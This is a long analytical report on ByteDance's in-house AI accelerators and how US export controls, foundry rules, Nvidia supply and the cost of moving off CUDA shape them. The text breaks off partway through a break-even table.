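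The rules depend on who owns the customer as well as where it is. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that a seller of advanced AI chips needs a licence whenever the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. ByteDance therefore cannot avoid the licence requirement by ordering through a foreign subsidiary. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes an 18-month enforcement gap that may have let Chinese firms buy chips this way, though Trump administration officials disputed that the gap existed.

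### How much arithmetic a chip may have

BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, as in manufacturers' specifications.

- **Nvidia H20:** 296 trillion 8-bit operations × 8 = 2,368
- **Nvidia H200:** 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations × 8 = 15,832

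Multiplying by the bit length stops a manufacturer from lowering the score by quoting a different number format. The H20's 148 trillion 16-bit operations also give a score of 2,368. If formats give different scores, the highest counts. Nvidia also advertises almost 4,000 trillion 8-bit operations for the H200, but that figure applies only when the chip can skip half the parameters because they are zero, and BIS does not count it.

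Performance density is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only silicon with the three-dimensional transistors that foundries generally use from the 16-nanometre generation onwards. BIS introduced it in October 2023 because customers could otherwise have bought many small, powerful chips, each under the TPP limit, and combined them. The H20 and H200 use the same 814-square-millimetre piece of silicon and have densities of 2.9 and 19.4 respectively.

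A data-centre chip falls under the controls in these cases:

| TPP | Density at which the controls begin |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any density |
| 2,400 to 4,799 | 1.6 |
| 1,600 to 2,399 | 3.2 |
| Below 1,600 | Not controlled |

The strictest treatment applies to chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if the density is at least 5.92. For controlled chips below those levels, the exporter can notify BIS in advance, and BIS then decides whether to require a licence. These thresholds date from October 2023, and the summary of the latest rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), lists no change to them.

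The H20 just fits. Its TPP is 32 points below 2,400, and its density is slightly below 3.2. ByteDance would have to aim for a similar point if it wanted a chip that stays outside the controls. How much arithmetic it could include depends on the chip's size:

| Advanced silicon in the package (mm²) | TPP must stay below | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1,600 | 200 |
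| 800 | 2,400 | 300 |
| 1,600 | 2,560 | 320 |
| 3,000 | 4,800 | 600 |

The 800-square-millimetre chip is the natural choice, because adding a second piece of silicon of the same size would provide only 7% more arithmetic. To double the arithmetic, ByteDance would need almost four times as much silicon, and most of the area would have to be used for something other than fast arithmetic. ByteDance could use some of that area for on-chip memory, as Groq does.

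A limit of 300 trillion operations per second hurts some services much more than others. In the earlier examples, the H20, which can perform almost exactly that many, generated text for a single user faster than an H100 but generated video far more slowly. Because the thresholds don't limit memory bandwidth, a chip that stays within them could still handle Doubao's decode phase well, but ByteDance would need six or seven such chips to match one H100 on Seedance.

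### What a foundry may make for ByteDance

A speed threshold can be enforced only if someone knows how fast the chip is. A foundry receives a chip's layout and the customer's description of it. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, published by the American think tank CSIS, explains that foundries had great difficulty detecting false descriptions. In 2024, for example, researchers found silicon made by TSMC inside a Huawei accelerator, although American rules had cut Huawei off from TSMC four years earlier.

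In January 2025 BIS answered with a rule that reversed the burden of proof, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A foundry must now presume that any logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process, or a more advanced one, is a data-centre accelerator in the most tightly controlled category. The original rule offered three ways to overcome this presumption:

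- BIS has approved or authorised the company that designed the chip.
- The foundry packages the chip outside China and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on a BIS list confirms the same.

Chips without HBM have a higher transistor limit, which rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, according to *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, a guide to the original rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

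ByteDance's larger chips would have had difficulty passing even these tests. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres. At the same density, a chip with 30 billion transistors would measure about 305 square millimetres, less than 40% of the area of the large accelerator in the yield example. The presumption also covers CPUs, and Amazon's Graviton3, launched in 2021, had about 55 billion transistors. A video chip would have had the best chance of passing, since it can be much smaller.

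In November 2026 BIS closed the two transistor routes to Chinese designers. 이형두 (2026) explains in the Korean newspaper ETNews (*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다*) that the routes no longer apply when the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, in several other countries of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The change was meant to stop Chinese investors from setting up shell companies in South-East Asia and splitting an AI design into chips small enough to pass the transistor test. The only route left for a company like ByteDance is to have an approved or authorised designer.

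The change took effect on 19 November. Three days later, Morales (2026) wrote in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* that TSMC had stopped deliveries while it worked out which customers could still prove that their chips complied. The pause reportedly also threatened chips for phones, televisions and cars, which shows how widely the presumption applies. It may be short, because TSMC has a strong commercial interest in finding a procedure for harmless chips and BIS can issue licences for them.

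ByteDance could apply for approval itself. BIS (2026) extended the deadline for applications to 31 December 2026, after which it may treat an applicant as authorised for 180 days. But BIS designed this temporary status for companies in Taiwan and in countries allied with the United States, and it excluded firms with Chinese parents. As a Beijing company that wants its own AI chips, ByteDance would be among the applicants least likely to be approved.

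Working with Qualcomm or MediaTek looks more promising, because BIS put both on its first list of approved designers in January 2025. If either one designs a chip to ByteDance's order, the foundry can rely on that company's status and then classify the chip by its actual performance. If ByteDance writes the RTL code and its partner does only the layout, BIS could regard ByteDance as the designer, and the partner's approval might not apply. This gives ByteDance a reason to buy more of the design from outside, though doing so would reduce the independence it was supposed to gain from having its own chip.

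### The controls on HBM

BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), issued that December, separately restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It covers memory stacks with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of stack area. A stack of HBM3, the generation used in the H100, delivers about 800 gigabytes per second from roughly 110 square millimetres, or more than 7 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. In practice the rule covers all current HBM, including HBM from South Korea.

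The rule applies to HBM stacks that haven't been packaged with a processor. Once they have, BIS classifies the package by the processor's performance, which is how Nvidia could sell the H20 in China with HBM inside. ByteDance can also import its own chip with HBM inside if a company outside China packages it, but it can't import Korean HBM and have a Chinese company do the packaging.

If ByteDance used a Chinese foundry, it would not need an approved designer, because BIS aimed that test at chips made abroad. But it would then need Chinese memory. Huawei has developed its own HBM for the Ascend 950, so this is possible, but Huawei also competes with ByteDance for the same factories.

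The most restrictive limit therefore depends on who designs the chip and where it is made. If ByteDance designs an accelerator itself and has TSMC or Samsung make it, the most restrictive limit is the requirement for an approved designer, which ByteDance can't meet by reducing the chip's performance. If an approved partner designs the chip, it is the TPP limit, which mainly affects video and long prompts. For a chip made in China, the shortage of HBM is likely to matter most, at least if the chip is meant to run a chatbot. A design that keeps the model in on-chip memory, like the one ByteDance is developing with InnoStar, would avoid the HBM controls.

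### Nvidia's access to China in 2025 and 2026

These limits matter more because ByteDance cannot freely buy what it wants from Nvidia. The American government changed its position on these sales three times between April 2025 and November 2026, and the Chinese government added obstacles of its own.

The Trump administration halted sales of the H20 in April 2025 and let Nvidia resume them three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. BIS imposed the halt by telling Nvidia directly that the H20 now needed a licence, citing the speed of the chip's memory and links, rather than by lowering the published thresholds. The Financial Times reported at the time that Intel had told Chinese customers of a similar requirement for chips with a memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second or more. Such notices bind only the companies that receive them, but they can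 require a licence even for a chip that is below every published threshold.

By the time the H20 was legal again, the Chinese government had become less keen on it. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia product made for China.

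The United States then eased its limits on much better chips. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,832 and bandwidth of 4,800, but Nvidia's newer B200, at 36,000 and 8,000, does not. The exporter has to certify, among other things, that American customers have enough supply and that production for China will not take foundry capacity away from them. The chips also had to pass through the United States, where the government collected 25% of the sale.

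The policy covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it, which excludes custom ByteDance chips. BIS would therefore consider a licence for an H200, but would start from a presumption of denial for a ByteDance design with a third of the H200's TPP.

Few H200s reached China. On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that exports to China had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported the same testimony. American reluctance was probably not the main cause, since three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed staff to approve the sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

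The main obstacle was the Chinese government, which approved the first H200 deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, only in August, through import licences for individual shipments. James reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) that American licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland. In Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, plausibly argues that Beijing is reluctant because it would rather create demand for Chinese chips than remain dependent on Nvidia's better ones.

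The 100,000 SeedChips that ByteDance hoped to make in 2026 would together have had about as much processing power as 15,000 H200s if each chip had stayed just below a TPP of 2,400.

On 17 November, Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company would stop selling the H200 in China. Jensen Huang, who had defended those sales for years, had stepped down days earlier. *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by Deccan Chronicle, describes the decision more broadly in its headline, as an end to sales of AI chips to China. BIS did not force Nvidia to withdraw. The January policy remains in place, so a later chief executive could return to the market, and makers of comparable chips can still apply for licences, but a company planning its data centres for 2027 can't count on either.

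### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent Nvidia chips that it was not allowed to buy. BIS had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The chips stayed abroad, in Malaysia or Singapore for instance, and the company received only the results.

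The November rule narrows that freedom considerably. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with Chinese parents. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, gives the limit as a total TPP of 12 million. That equals about 758 H200s or 333 B200s, far fewer than a company of ByteDance's size would use for a large model. Operators can't avoid the limit by spreading chips over several sites, because linked data centres count as one.

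*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the rule as restricting sales to data centres in countries under American arms embargoes. The rule's text also covers data centres anywhere that serve companies from those countries. It also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has an American parent company and the exporter reports the transaction.

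Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS will consider applications case by case. Morrison Foerster says some of the rule's statements about whether earlier arrangements were legal are contestable, so data-centre operators may challenge them.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, and BIS names social media companies as an example. ByteDance can therefore keep renting American chips abroad to choose videos for TikTok's users, but probably not to train the models behind Doubao or Seedance. An operator might struggle to tell the two uses apart, since the same GPUs can do both.

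The rule makes a successful accelerator more valuable to ByteDance, because renting was its main alternative to buying, but the same document makes that accelerator harder to manufacture.

### Compliance or loophole

Nvidia has designed chips around American limits more than once. The first controls, in October 2022, covered chips that exceeded both a limit on arithmetic performance and a limit on the speed of links between chips, so Nvidia made the H800, which had slower links. A year later BIS dropped the link speed criterion, which brought the H800 under control, and Nvidia responded with the H20. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a threshold to enable AI in China, she would control it the very next day. The government did not stop the H20 until April 2025, and it reversed that decision three months later.

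A ByteDance chip with a TPP of 2,390 would raise the same dispute. One view is that it would comply with the rule as intended, because BIS publishes exact numbers so that companies know what they may sell. On this view, if officials punish designs for being close to the limit, companies can no longer rely on it to know what is allowed and have less reason to respect it. In the case of Nvidia's chips, Huang also argued that leaving the Chinese market would harm the American technology industry.

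Critics reply that the thresholds measure the wrong thing. The H20 has 85% less arithmetic throughput than the H200 but only 17% less memory bandwidth, so the control slows a chatbot much less than the TPP figures suggest. The rules also limit the performance of each chip but not the number of chips a company can buy, so ByteDance could order hundreds of thousands of H20s.

"Loophole" is a poor description of the law, because staying under a published limit is not evasion. Evasion would be lying to a foundry about a chip's performance or splitting a design among shell companies. The objection is strong as a criticism of the policy if the United States wants to limit how many people Chinese AI companies can serve. It is weaker if the aim is to slow the training of new models, which needs the arithmetic performance that the thresholds do restrict.

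The commercial argument is also weaker for ByteDance's chip than for the H20. Selling H20s earns Nvidia revenue and keeps Chinese programmers on its software. An in-house chip does neither, although Qualcomm would earn something if it helped make the chip. Developing the chip would also give ByteDance experience it could use on the next one.

BIS could settle the matter by adding memory bandwidth to the thresholds. It has already used that measure in its 2025 notices and in the H200 policy. A general limit of 1,400 gigabytes per second would severely restrict an inference chip. The 20-billion-parameter model in the earlier example could produce at most 70 tokens a second for one user, compared with 200 on the H20. ByteDance could no longer make up for weak arithmetic with fast memory.

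The November rule does not contain such a limit, but it could still change. BIS issued it as an interim rule, which applies immediately, and is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Chip designers and foundries will probably ask BIS to loosen the rule for ordinary phone and car chips, which it could do without helping ByteDance's accelerator. Pressure from Congress points towards stricter enforcement. According to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*, a member of the House has called on the government to enforce the foundry rule, and Morrison Foerster notes predictions of intense congressional oversight of how the administration handles chips for China.

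## What ByteDance runs on now, and the cost of leaving Nvidia's software

ByteDance had not deployed its own AI chips on a large scale by November 2026, so Doubao and Seedance still depend on chips that other companies designed. ByteDance does not publish a list of its hardware. Most news reports about its hardware cover orders and negotiations, and some of those chips may never arrive.

### Demand and spending

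Volcano Engine said in December 2025 that the Doubao models were processing more than 50 trillion tokens a day, over ten times as many as a year earlier. That is about 580 million tokens a second. The H20 in the earlier example could process at most 7,400 tokens a second with a 20-billion-parameter model, so handling this traffic at that rate would take about 78,000 H20s running nonstop. The real number could be higher or lower, because ByteDance does not disclose the size of the Doubao models. ByteDance also needs spare capacity for the busiest hours, and more chips for Seedance and for training.

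ByteDance's reported spending plans grew quickly during 2026. In February, a Reuters source put its AI procurement for the year at 160 billion yuan ($22 billion). In May, Feng (2026) reported in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* that the company had increased its capital spending plan as memory prices rose, and that Chinese AI chips would get a larger share. By August, ByteDance was considering spending up to $70 billion in 2026, more than twice its 2025 total, and had discussed $100 billion for 2027 if business conditions stayed good, according to Bloomberg's sources as cited in 凤凰网's *字节跳动获超过300亿美元巨额银行贷款* (2026). Bloomberg repeated both figures in October, according to DoNews.

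The February and August figures may not cover the same things. Capital spending includes buildings, power equipment and networks as well as chips, so spending on accelerators is well below $70 billion. The four largest American data-centre companies together planned to spend up to $725 billion in 2026, an average of up to about $181 billion each.

ByteDance can't easily pay for this out of profit. Its net profit for the first half of 2026 fell slightly to $20 billion while revenue grew around 30%, according to The Information's *ByteDance's First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. In July the company began seeking a $20 billion loan, and banks offered more than $30 billion. It was reportedly preparing to borrow $29.6 billion, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly lines up a $29.6 billion syndicated loan* (2026).

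The $100 billion figure for 2027 now looks less likely. Bloomberg's sources described it before the US government tightened its rules in November. In December, three people told Reuters they expected AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026).

### Nvidia chips in China

ByteDance still has the Nvidia chips it bought in earlier years, and new export rules do not stop them from working. The research firm Omdia estimated that ByteDance bought about 230,000 in 2024, including H20s. In 2025 it bought more Nvidia chips than any other Chinese company. When Jensen Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to almost nothing, he was referring to new sales, not the machines already running in Chinese data centres.

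New supply is much less certain. The Chinese government approved the first H200 deliveries to ByteDance in August, but in November Nvidia said it would stop selling that chip in China. The largest reported order is for the RTX PRO 5500, a less powerful workstation card that American rules allow Nvidia to sell there. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent together ordered more than three million of them at about $11,400 each, according to *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), a Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg. The story does not give ByteDance's share.

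One source said Nvidia had told partners to expect 5% to 10% of what they had requested. For the three companies, this would mean roughly 150,000 to 300,000 cards, worth $1.7 billion to $3.4 billion. Another source said Nvidia could make no more than three million of these cards for the whole world in 2027, while Chinese customers had ordered more than six million. Customers who expect rationing often order more than they need, so the $35 billion is a poor measure of demand and is even less reliable as a forecast of deliveries.

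Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, adds that the buyers wanted the cards mainly for inference and expected samples in December and commercial deliveries from early 2027. A year earlier, Chinese companies had shown little interest in a similar card because they hoped Washington would soon allow something better. It is unclear whether Nvidia's November decision on the H200 affects these orders.

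### Nvidia chips abroad

Outside China, ByteDance has had access to chips that it can't buy at home. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, describes capacity in a Norwegian data centre run by Nscale, a British company that rents out computing power. ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary, Spring, signed the contract and accounted for 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. This evidence is stronger than most of what is known about ByteDance's hardware because it comes from company filings rather than anonymous sources.

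Two thousand B200s have a combined TPP of 72 million, six times the limit at which the November rule can require the exporter to have a licence. Nscale also has leasing deals worth about $3 billion with Chinese companies, including ByteDance and Tencent, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), citing the Financial Times. EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026) says the deals are at different stages, so the total includes capacity that customers cannot use yet. Tencent's part involves about 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Indonesia.

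South-East Asia, where Chinese companies rent most of their foreign capacity, has become less reliable. Nvidia told partners there that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). The effects on smaller companies show what ByteDance could face. Z.AI fell behind schedule on its next main model, and Moonshot warned that its major releases could come more than a year apart instead of every six months. ByteDance has more chips of its own to fall back on than they do, but also far more users to serve.

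### Chinese suppliers

Two sources told Reuters in December that ByteDance was moving part of its 2027 Nvidia budget to Chinese chips. They expected it to spend more on its own chips and to keep buying from Huawei and Cambricon, its long-standing suppliers. The company had not decided how much to move, because it was waiting to see how strictly the US government would enforce the new rules. Neither supplier's deliveries to ByteDance are public.

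A third supplier is Iluvatar CoreX, a Shanghai GPU maker. ARY News' *ByteDance to purchase AI chips from Iluvatar CoreX* (2026), a Reuters story of 15 June, reported that talks were continuing and that Iluvatar was expected to ship at least 50,000 chips to ByteDance in 2026, mostly for inference. Three days later, Liu (2026) wrote in the South China Morning Post that ByteDance had already bought tens of thousands of Iluvatar processors at a favourable price. The two accounts may describe the same order at different stages, so adding their figures could count the same chips twice.

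Even 50,000 of these chips would be a small purchase for ByteDance. Huatai Securities, a Chinese broker, estimated the average price of Iluvatar's inference chips at about $1,775. At that price the order would cost $89 million, or about 0.13% of $70 billion. An RTX PRO 5500 costs more than six times as much as an Iluvatar chip. Price is not a reliable guide to speed, but the difference is a reason not to treat one Chinese chip as a replacement for one Nvidia card. The order would be large for Iluvatar, which Huatai expected to ship only slightly more than 100,000 chips to all its customers that year.

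ByteDance was also considering Baidu's Kunlunxin chips, but Reuters reported no order or delivery in June.

| Supply | Delivered or in use | Ordered, expected or under discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips bought in earlier years | About 230,000 from 2024 alone, by Omdia's estimate, and more from 2025 | None |
| Nvidia H200 | China approved the first deliveries in August 2026 | Nvidia said in November that it would stop selling the chip in China |
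| Nvidia RTX PRO 5500 | None reported; samples due in December 2026 | A share of more than three million cards, of which Nvidia may supply 5% to 10% |
| Nvidia chips rented from Nscale | More than 2,000 B200s in Norway | Further leases at different stages |
| Huawei and Cambricon | Regular purchases in undisclosed quantities | More purchases planned for 2027 |
| Iluvatar CoreX | Tens of thousands bought by June 2026; deliveries unconfirmed | At least 50,000 expected in 2026, possibly including those already bought |
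| Baidu's Kunlunxin | None reported | Under consideration in June 2026 |

Chip production limits how far ByteDance can go in this direction. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones do less work per unit of energy. China has plenty of electricity, so power is not the obstacle. One site can't show how many chips Huawei could sell to ByteDance, but Reuters' sources also said that Chinese production was well short of demand, and SMIC, China's leading foundry, has had trouble expanding.

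Other large buyers want the same chips. On 20 November China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, began buying AI systems with 52,160 accelerators, about 2.5 times as many as in its previous round, according to 吕. China Telecom is seeking 5,248 AI servers and related equipment for up to 25.8 billion yuan.

### Training Seed-OSS on Chinese chips

In early December Zhu Wenjia, a senior manager in the Seed research group, said at an award ceremony that ByteDance had pre-trained its Seed-OSS models on Chinese cards. 东方财富网's *字节Seed：未来国产算力可能会为大规模训练提供关键支撑* (2026) quotes Zhu as saying that the experience would help with larger training runs on the next generation of Chinese hardware.

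In August 2025, ByteDance released Seed-OSS, a family of openly available language models. They are dense models with 36 billion parameters, trained on 12 trillion tokens.

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so Seed-OSS needed 6 × 36 billion × 12 trillion, or about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations. For example, a chip with a peak of 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second that averaged 40% of that speed would complete 120 trillion a second, and the job would take about 250,000 chip-days. A cluster of 5,000 such chips would finish in 50 days. At 20%, it would need 100 days.

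ByteDance has not said which figures are closest to the truth. It has also not disclosed who made the chips, how many it used, how long the run took, what share of their peak speed the chips reached or how often they failed. Zhu did not say that the chips handled the later stages of training. Without this information, an outsider can't tell whether the run was economical or a costly experiment. The result still shows that ByteDance completed a large pre-training run on Chinese hardware.

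TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) describes reported plans for a far larger model, which would be much harder to train. If a model of that size used 150 billion parameters per token and ByteDance trained it on 30 trillion tokens, training would take about ten times as many operations as it did for Seed-OSS. That would take 500 days on the hypothetical cluster, or 50 days on 50,000 chips. A mixture-of-experts model would also put more strain on the links between chips, because the chips have to send each token to the right experts and collect the results.

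Zhu said that ByteDance had a large gap to close with the leading American laboratories. Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips, Shuns Shortcuts* (2026) reports Seed's estimate that those laboratories pre-train on nearly 200 trillion tokens, more than 16 times as many as Seed-OSS used. The article also cites Citic Securities, which expects Chinese chips to meet the needs of more large models in 2027. That forecast is plausible for inference and moderately sized training runs, but Seed-OSS is weak evidence that Chinese chips can handle the largest runs.

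### What CUDA provides

Switching to any of the Chinese suppliers means replacing CUDA, Nvidia's large collection of programming tools. It includes a version of C++ for programs that run on thousands of threads, a compiler, and libraries of routines that Nvidia has tuned for each generation of GPU. One library, cuBLAS, multiplies matrices, and another, NCCL, moves data between GPUs. CUDA also has tools for finding out why a program is slow or gives wrong results.

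Most AI researchers rarely write CUDA code. They use a framework such as PyTorch, in which multiplying two tables of numbers takes one short line of code. On an Nvidia GPU, PyTorch checks the size and number format of the tables, picks a suitable routine from Nvidia's libraries and starts it on the GPU. The same line works on a Huawei or ByteDance chip only if someone has written an equivalent routine and connected it to PyTorch. Changing chips may therefore require few changes to the model's code but a lot of new software underneath it.

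### Moving a model to another chip

Engineers first list the operators the model uses and check which ones the new chip supports. They then write the missing ones and tune those that take the most time.

Tuning often means combining operators. A model might apply three simple operations in a row to a table with 8,000 rows and 5,000 columns of 16-bit numbers, which takes up 80 MB. If each operation reads the table from memory and writes it back, the chip moves 480 MB. A combined operator reads the table once, does all three calculations and writes the result once, which moves 160 MB. At the H20's memory speed, that cuts the time from 0.12 to 0.04 milliseconds. A model repeats such steps in every layer, so these tiny savings add up.

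Even very good tuning, such as DeepSeek's work on the Ascend 950, does not make a chip as fast as Nvidia's. DeepSeek reached 425 trillion operations per second. If those operations were on 16-bit numbers, a program using only half of an H100's 16-bit speed would still be faster.

#### Compilers

Writing every operator by hand is slow, so many engineers use Triton, an open-source language that resembles Python. Its compiler handles many of the chip-specific details.

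For example, a chip has to multiply large matrices in blocks that fit into its fast memory. A block of 128 rows and 128 columns of 16-bit numbers takes up 32 KB, so one block from each of two matrices takes up 64 KB. Each processor on an H100 has 228 KB of shared memory, so it can load the next blocks while it multiplies the current ones. A processor with only 64 KB would have to finish multiplying before it could load the next blocks, unless the compiler used smaller ones. Code that is fast on one chip can therefore be slow on another even when it runs correctly, and engineers have to adapt the compiler to each new design.

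#### Communication between chips

A model that runs on many chips also needs a replacement for NCCL, Nvidia's library for moving data between chips. A 2-billion-parameter model, for example, is small enough for every chip to hold a full copy during training. After each step, the chips have to combine their corrections to the parameters, which take up 4 GB per chip at two bytes each. With a common method, every chip sends almost 8 GB, which takes about 0.16 seconds over a link of 50 GB per second.

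If the calculation takes 0.3 seconds and the chips start sending only when it is finished, communication makes each step more than 50% longer. Good software can avoid most of this delay by sending the first corrections while the chip is still calculating the rest. This is difficult to program because a chip that reads data before it has fully arrived may produce a wrong result without warning.

#### Checking the numbers

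Two working chips can give different answers to the same calculation because they round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In bfloat16, adding 0.003 to 1 twice gives 1, because each sum rounds back to 1. If the two small numbers are added first, they make 0.006, and adding that to 1 gives about 1.008.

Engineers therefore can't require identical results. They run the same input through both chips, compare the outputs of each operator and decide how much difference is acceptable. Then they compare the model's full answers and its scores on standard tests. For training, they also run both systems for some time and check that the model's error falls at the same rate on both.

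#### Serving users

The last part is the software that handles user requests. It groups them into batches, divides memory among their KV caches and moves work away from chips that fail. Engineers have to adjust it to each chip's memory and links.

Sometimes it is easier to change the model as well. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, adapted its M4 model to Huawei's Ascend 950DT and to a chip from Alibaba's T-Head. 吕 reports that MiniMax cut the KV cache for each token to a quarter of its previous size and moved most of it to solid-state drives, because HBM was scarce. According to the company, this made prefill about 4.5 times as fast and decode 8 times as fast. These gains come largely from the new design, so they are not evidence that the Chinese chips outperform Nvidia's. They do show how much a company can gain when it controls both the model and the serving software, as ByteDance does.

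### What the work costs

Wages are a small part of ByteDance's budget, but the wages for adapting its software to a new chip can be a large part of that chip's cost. In a hypothetical case, 200 engineers at $250,000 a year would cost $50 million for one year of this work. Spread over 500,000 chips, that is $100 each, but over 50,000 chips it is $1,000 each, more than half the estimated price of an Iluvatar inference chip. A port could take far fewer people. Some Chinese GPU makers also reduce the work by writing software that accepts programs written for CUDA. This helps less with chips built very differently from a GPU, such as Huawei's Ascend or the accelerator ByteDance planned along the lines of Google's TPU.

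ByteDance also faces more porting work with every important change to its models. When Seed's researchers invent a new kind of attention, ByteDance could need five versions of it, one each for Nvidia, Huawei, Cambricon, Iluvatar and its own accelerator. It can limit this work by giving each chip a narrow job. For example, a service that runs one stable model on Iluvatar chips needs only that model's operators.

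Delays in adapting software to Chinese chips may cost ByteDance more than the wages of the people doing the work. If a new model runs on Nvidia's chips on the first day but takes three more months to run on Chinese chips, ByteDance has less useful work for its Chinese chips in the meantime.

### Evidence from ByteDance's own research

ByteDance's published work shows that its engineers can write this kind of software. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes training a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 Nvidia GPUs. The system used 55.2% of the GPUs' peak arithmetic speed, 1.34 times as much as Megatron-LM, Nvidia's own training software. Many of the improvements were in communication and fault recovery, which any large cluster needs.

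For MegaScale-Infer, the system that splits a model between H20 and L40S GPUs, ByteDance replaced an important piece of Nvidia's software but kept Nvidia's hardware. Its engineers found NCCL, Nvidia's communication library, poorly suited to sending tokens from one group of GPUs to another, so they wrote their own library for that job. In their tests, it moved 4.2 times as much data per second as NCCL and had 68.2% lower latency.

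*Triton-distributed* (2025), by Zheng, Bao and colleagues, is the most relevant to changing suppliers. It extends the Triton compiler so that engineers can write calculation and communication between chips together in Python and have the chips do both at once. The ByteDance team tested it on Nvidia and AMD GPUs, in systems of up to 64 devices, and in many cases the compiled programs were faster than code that experts had tuned by hand. It could reduce the work of later ports, because engineers can reuse much of the program and change the compiler instead.

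But sixty-four devices are few compared with a large training cluster, and AMD's GPUs work much like Nvidia's, whereas a chip built around a large grid of multipliers needs a different compiler strategy. The papers are therefore strong evidence of skill but weaker evidence that ByteDance can move quickly to an unfamiliar design. Seed-OSS is more convincing evidence of that, since a full pre-training run requires working operators, communication and numerical checks all at once. The slow progress with the operators for Ada and SeedChip suggests that ByteDance has more trouble assigning enough people to the work than knowing how to do it.

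## When a company's own chip pays for itself

A company spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a custom chip before it has a single one that works. Wages, design software, licensed circuit blocks, masks and new software cost about the same whether the company then makes a thousand chips or a million. It recovers this fixed cost only if each chip does its work more cheaply than a bought one would:

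Break-even volume = fixed development cost ÷ saving per unit of work

A unit of work here means whatever one bought chip does over its life.

### An invented example

ByteDance has not disclosed what its accelerator costs to develop or make, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose development costs $500 million, a bought chip costs $12,000, and ByteDance's own chip costs $7,000 to manufacture, package and test. If both chips do the same work, ByteDance saves $5,000 each time it uses its own, and it breaks even at 100,000 chips.

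If ByteDance's chip does only 70% of the work of a bought chip, the company needs 1.43 of its own to replace one. Each replacement then costs $10,000, and the saving shrinks to $2,000. To recover its $500 million, ByteDance has to replace 250,000 bought chips, which takes about 357,000 of its own.

| Own chip's performance, relative to the bought chip | Cost per unit of work | Own chips needed to break even | Gain or loss after 350,000 chips |
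|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $7,000 | 100,000 | $1,250 million gain |
| 90% | $7,778 | 132,000 | $830 million gain |
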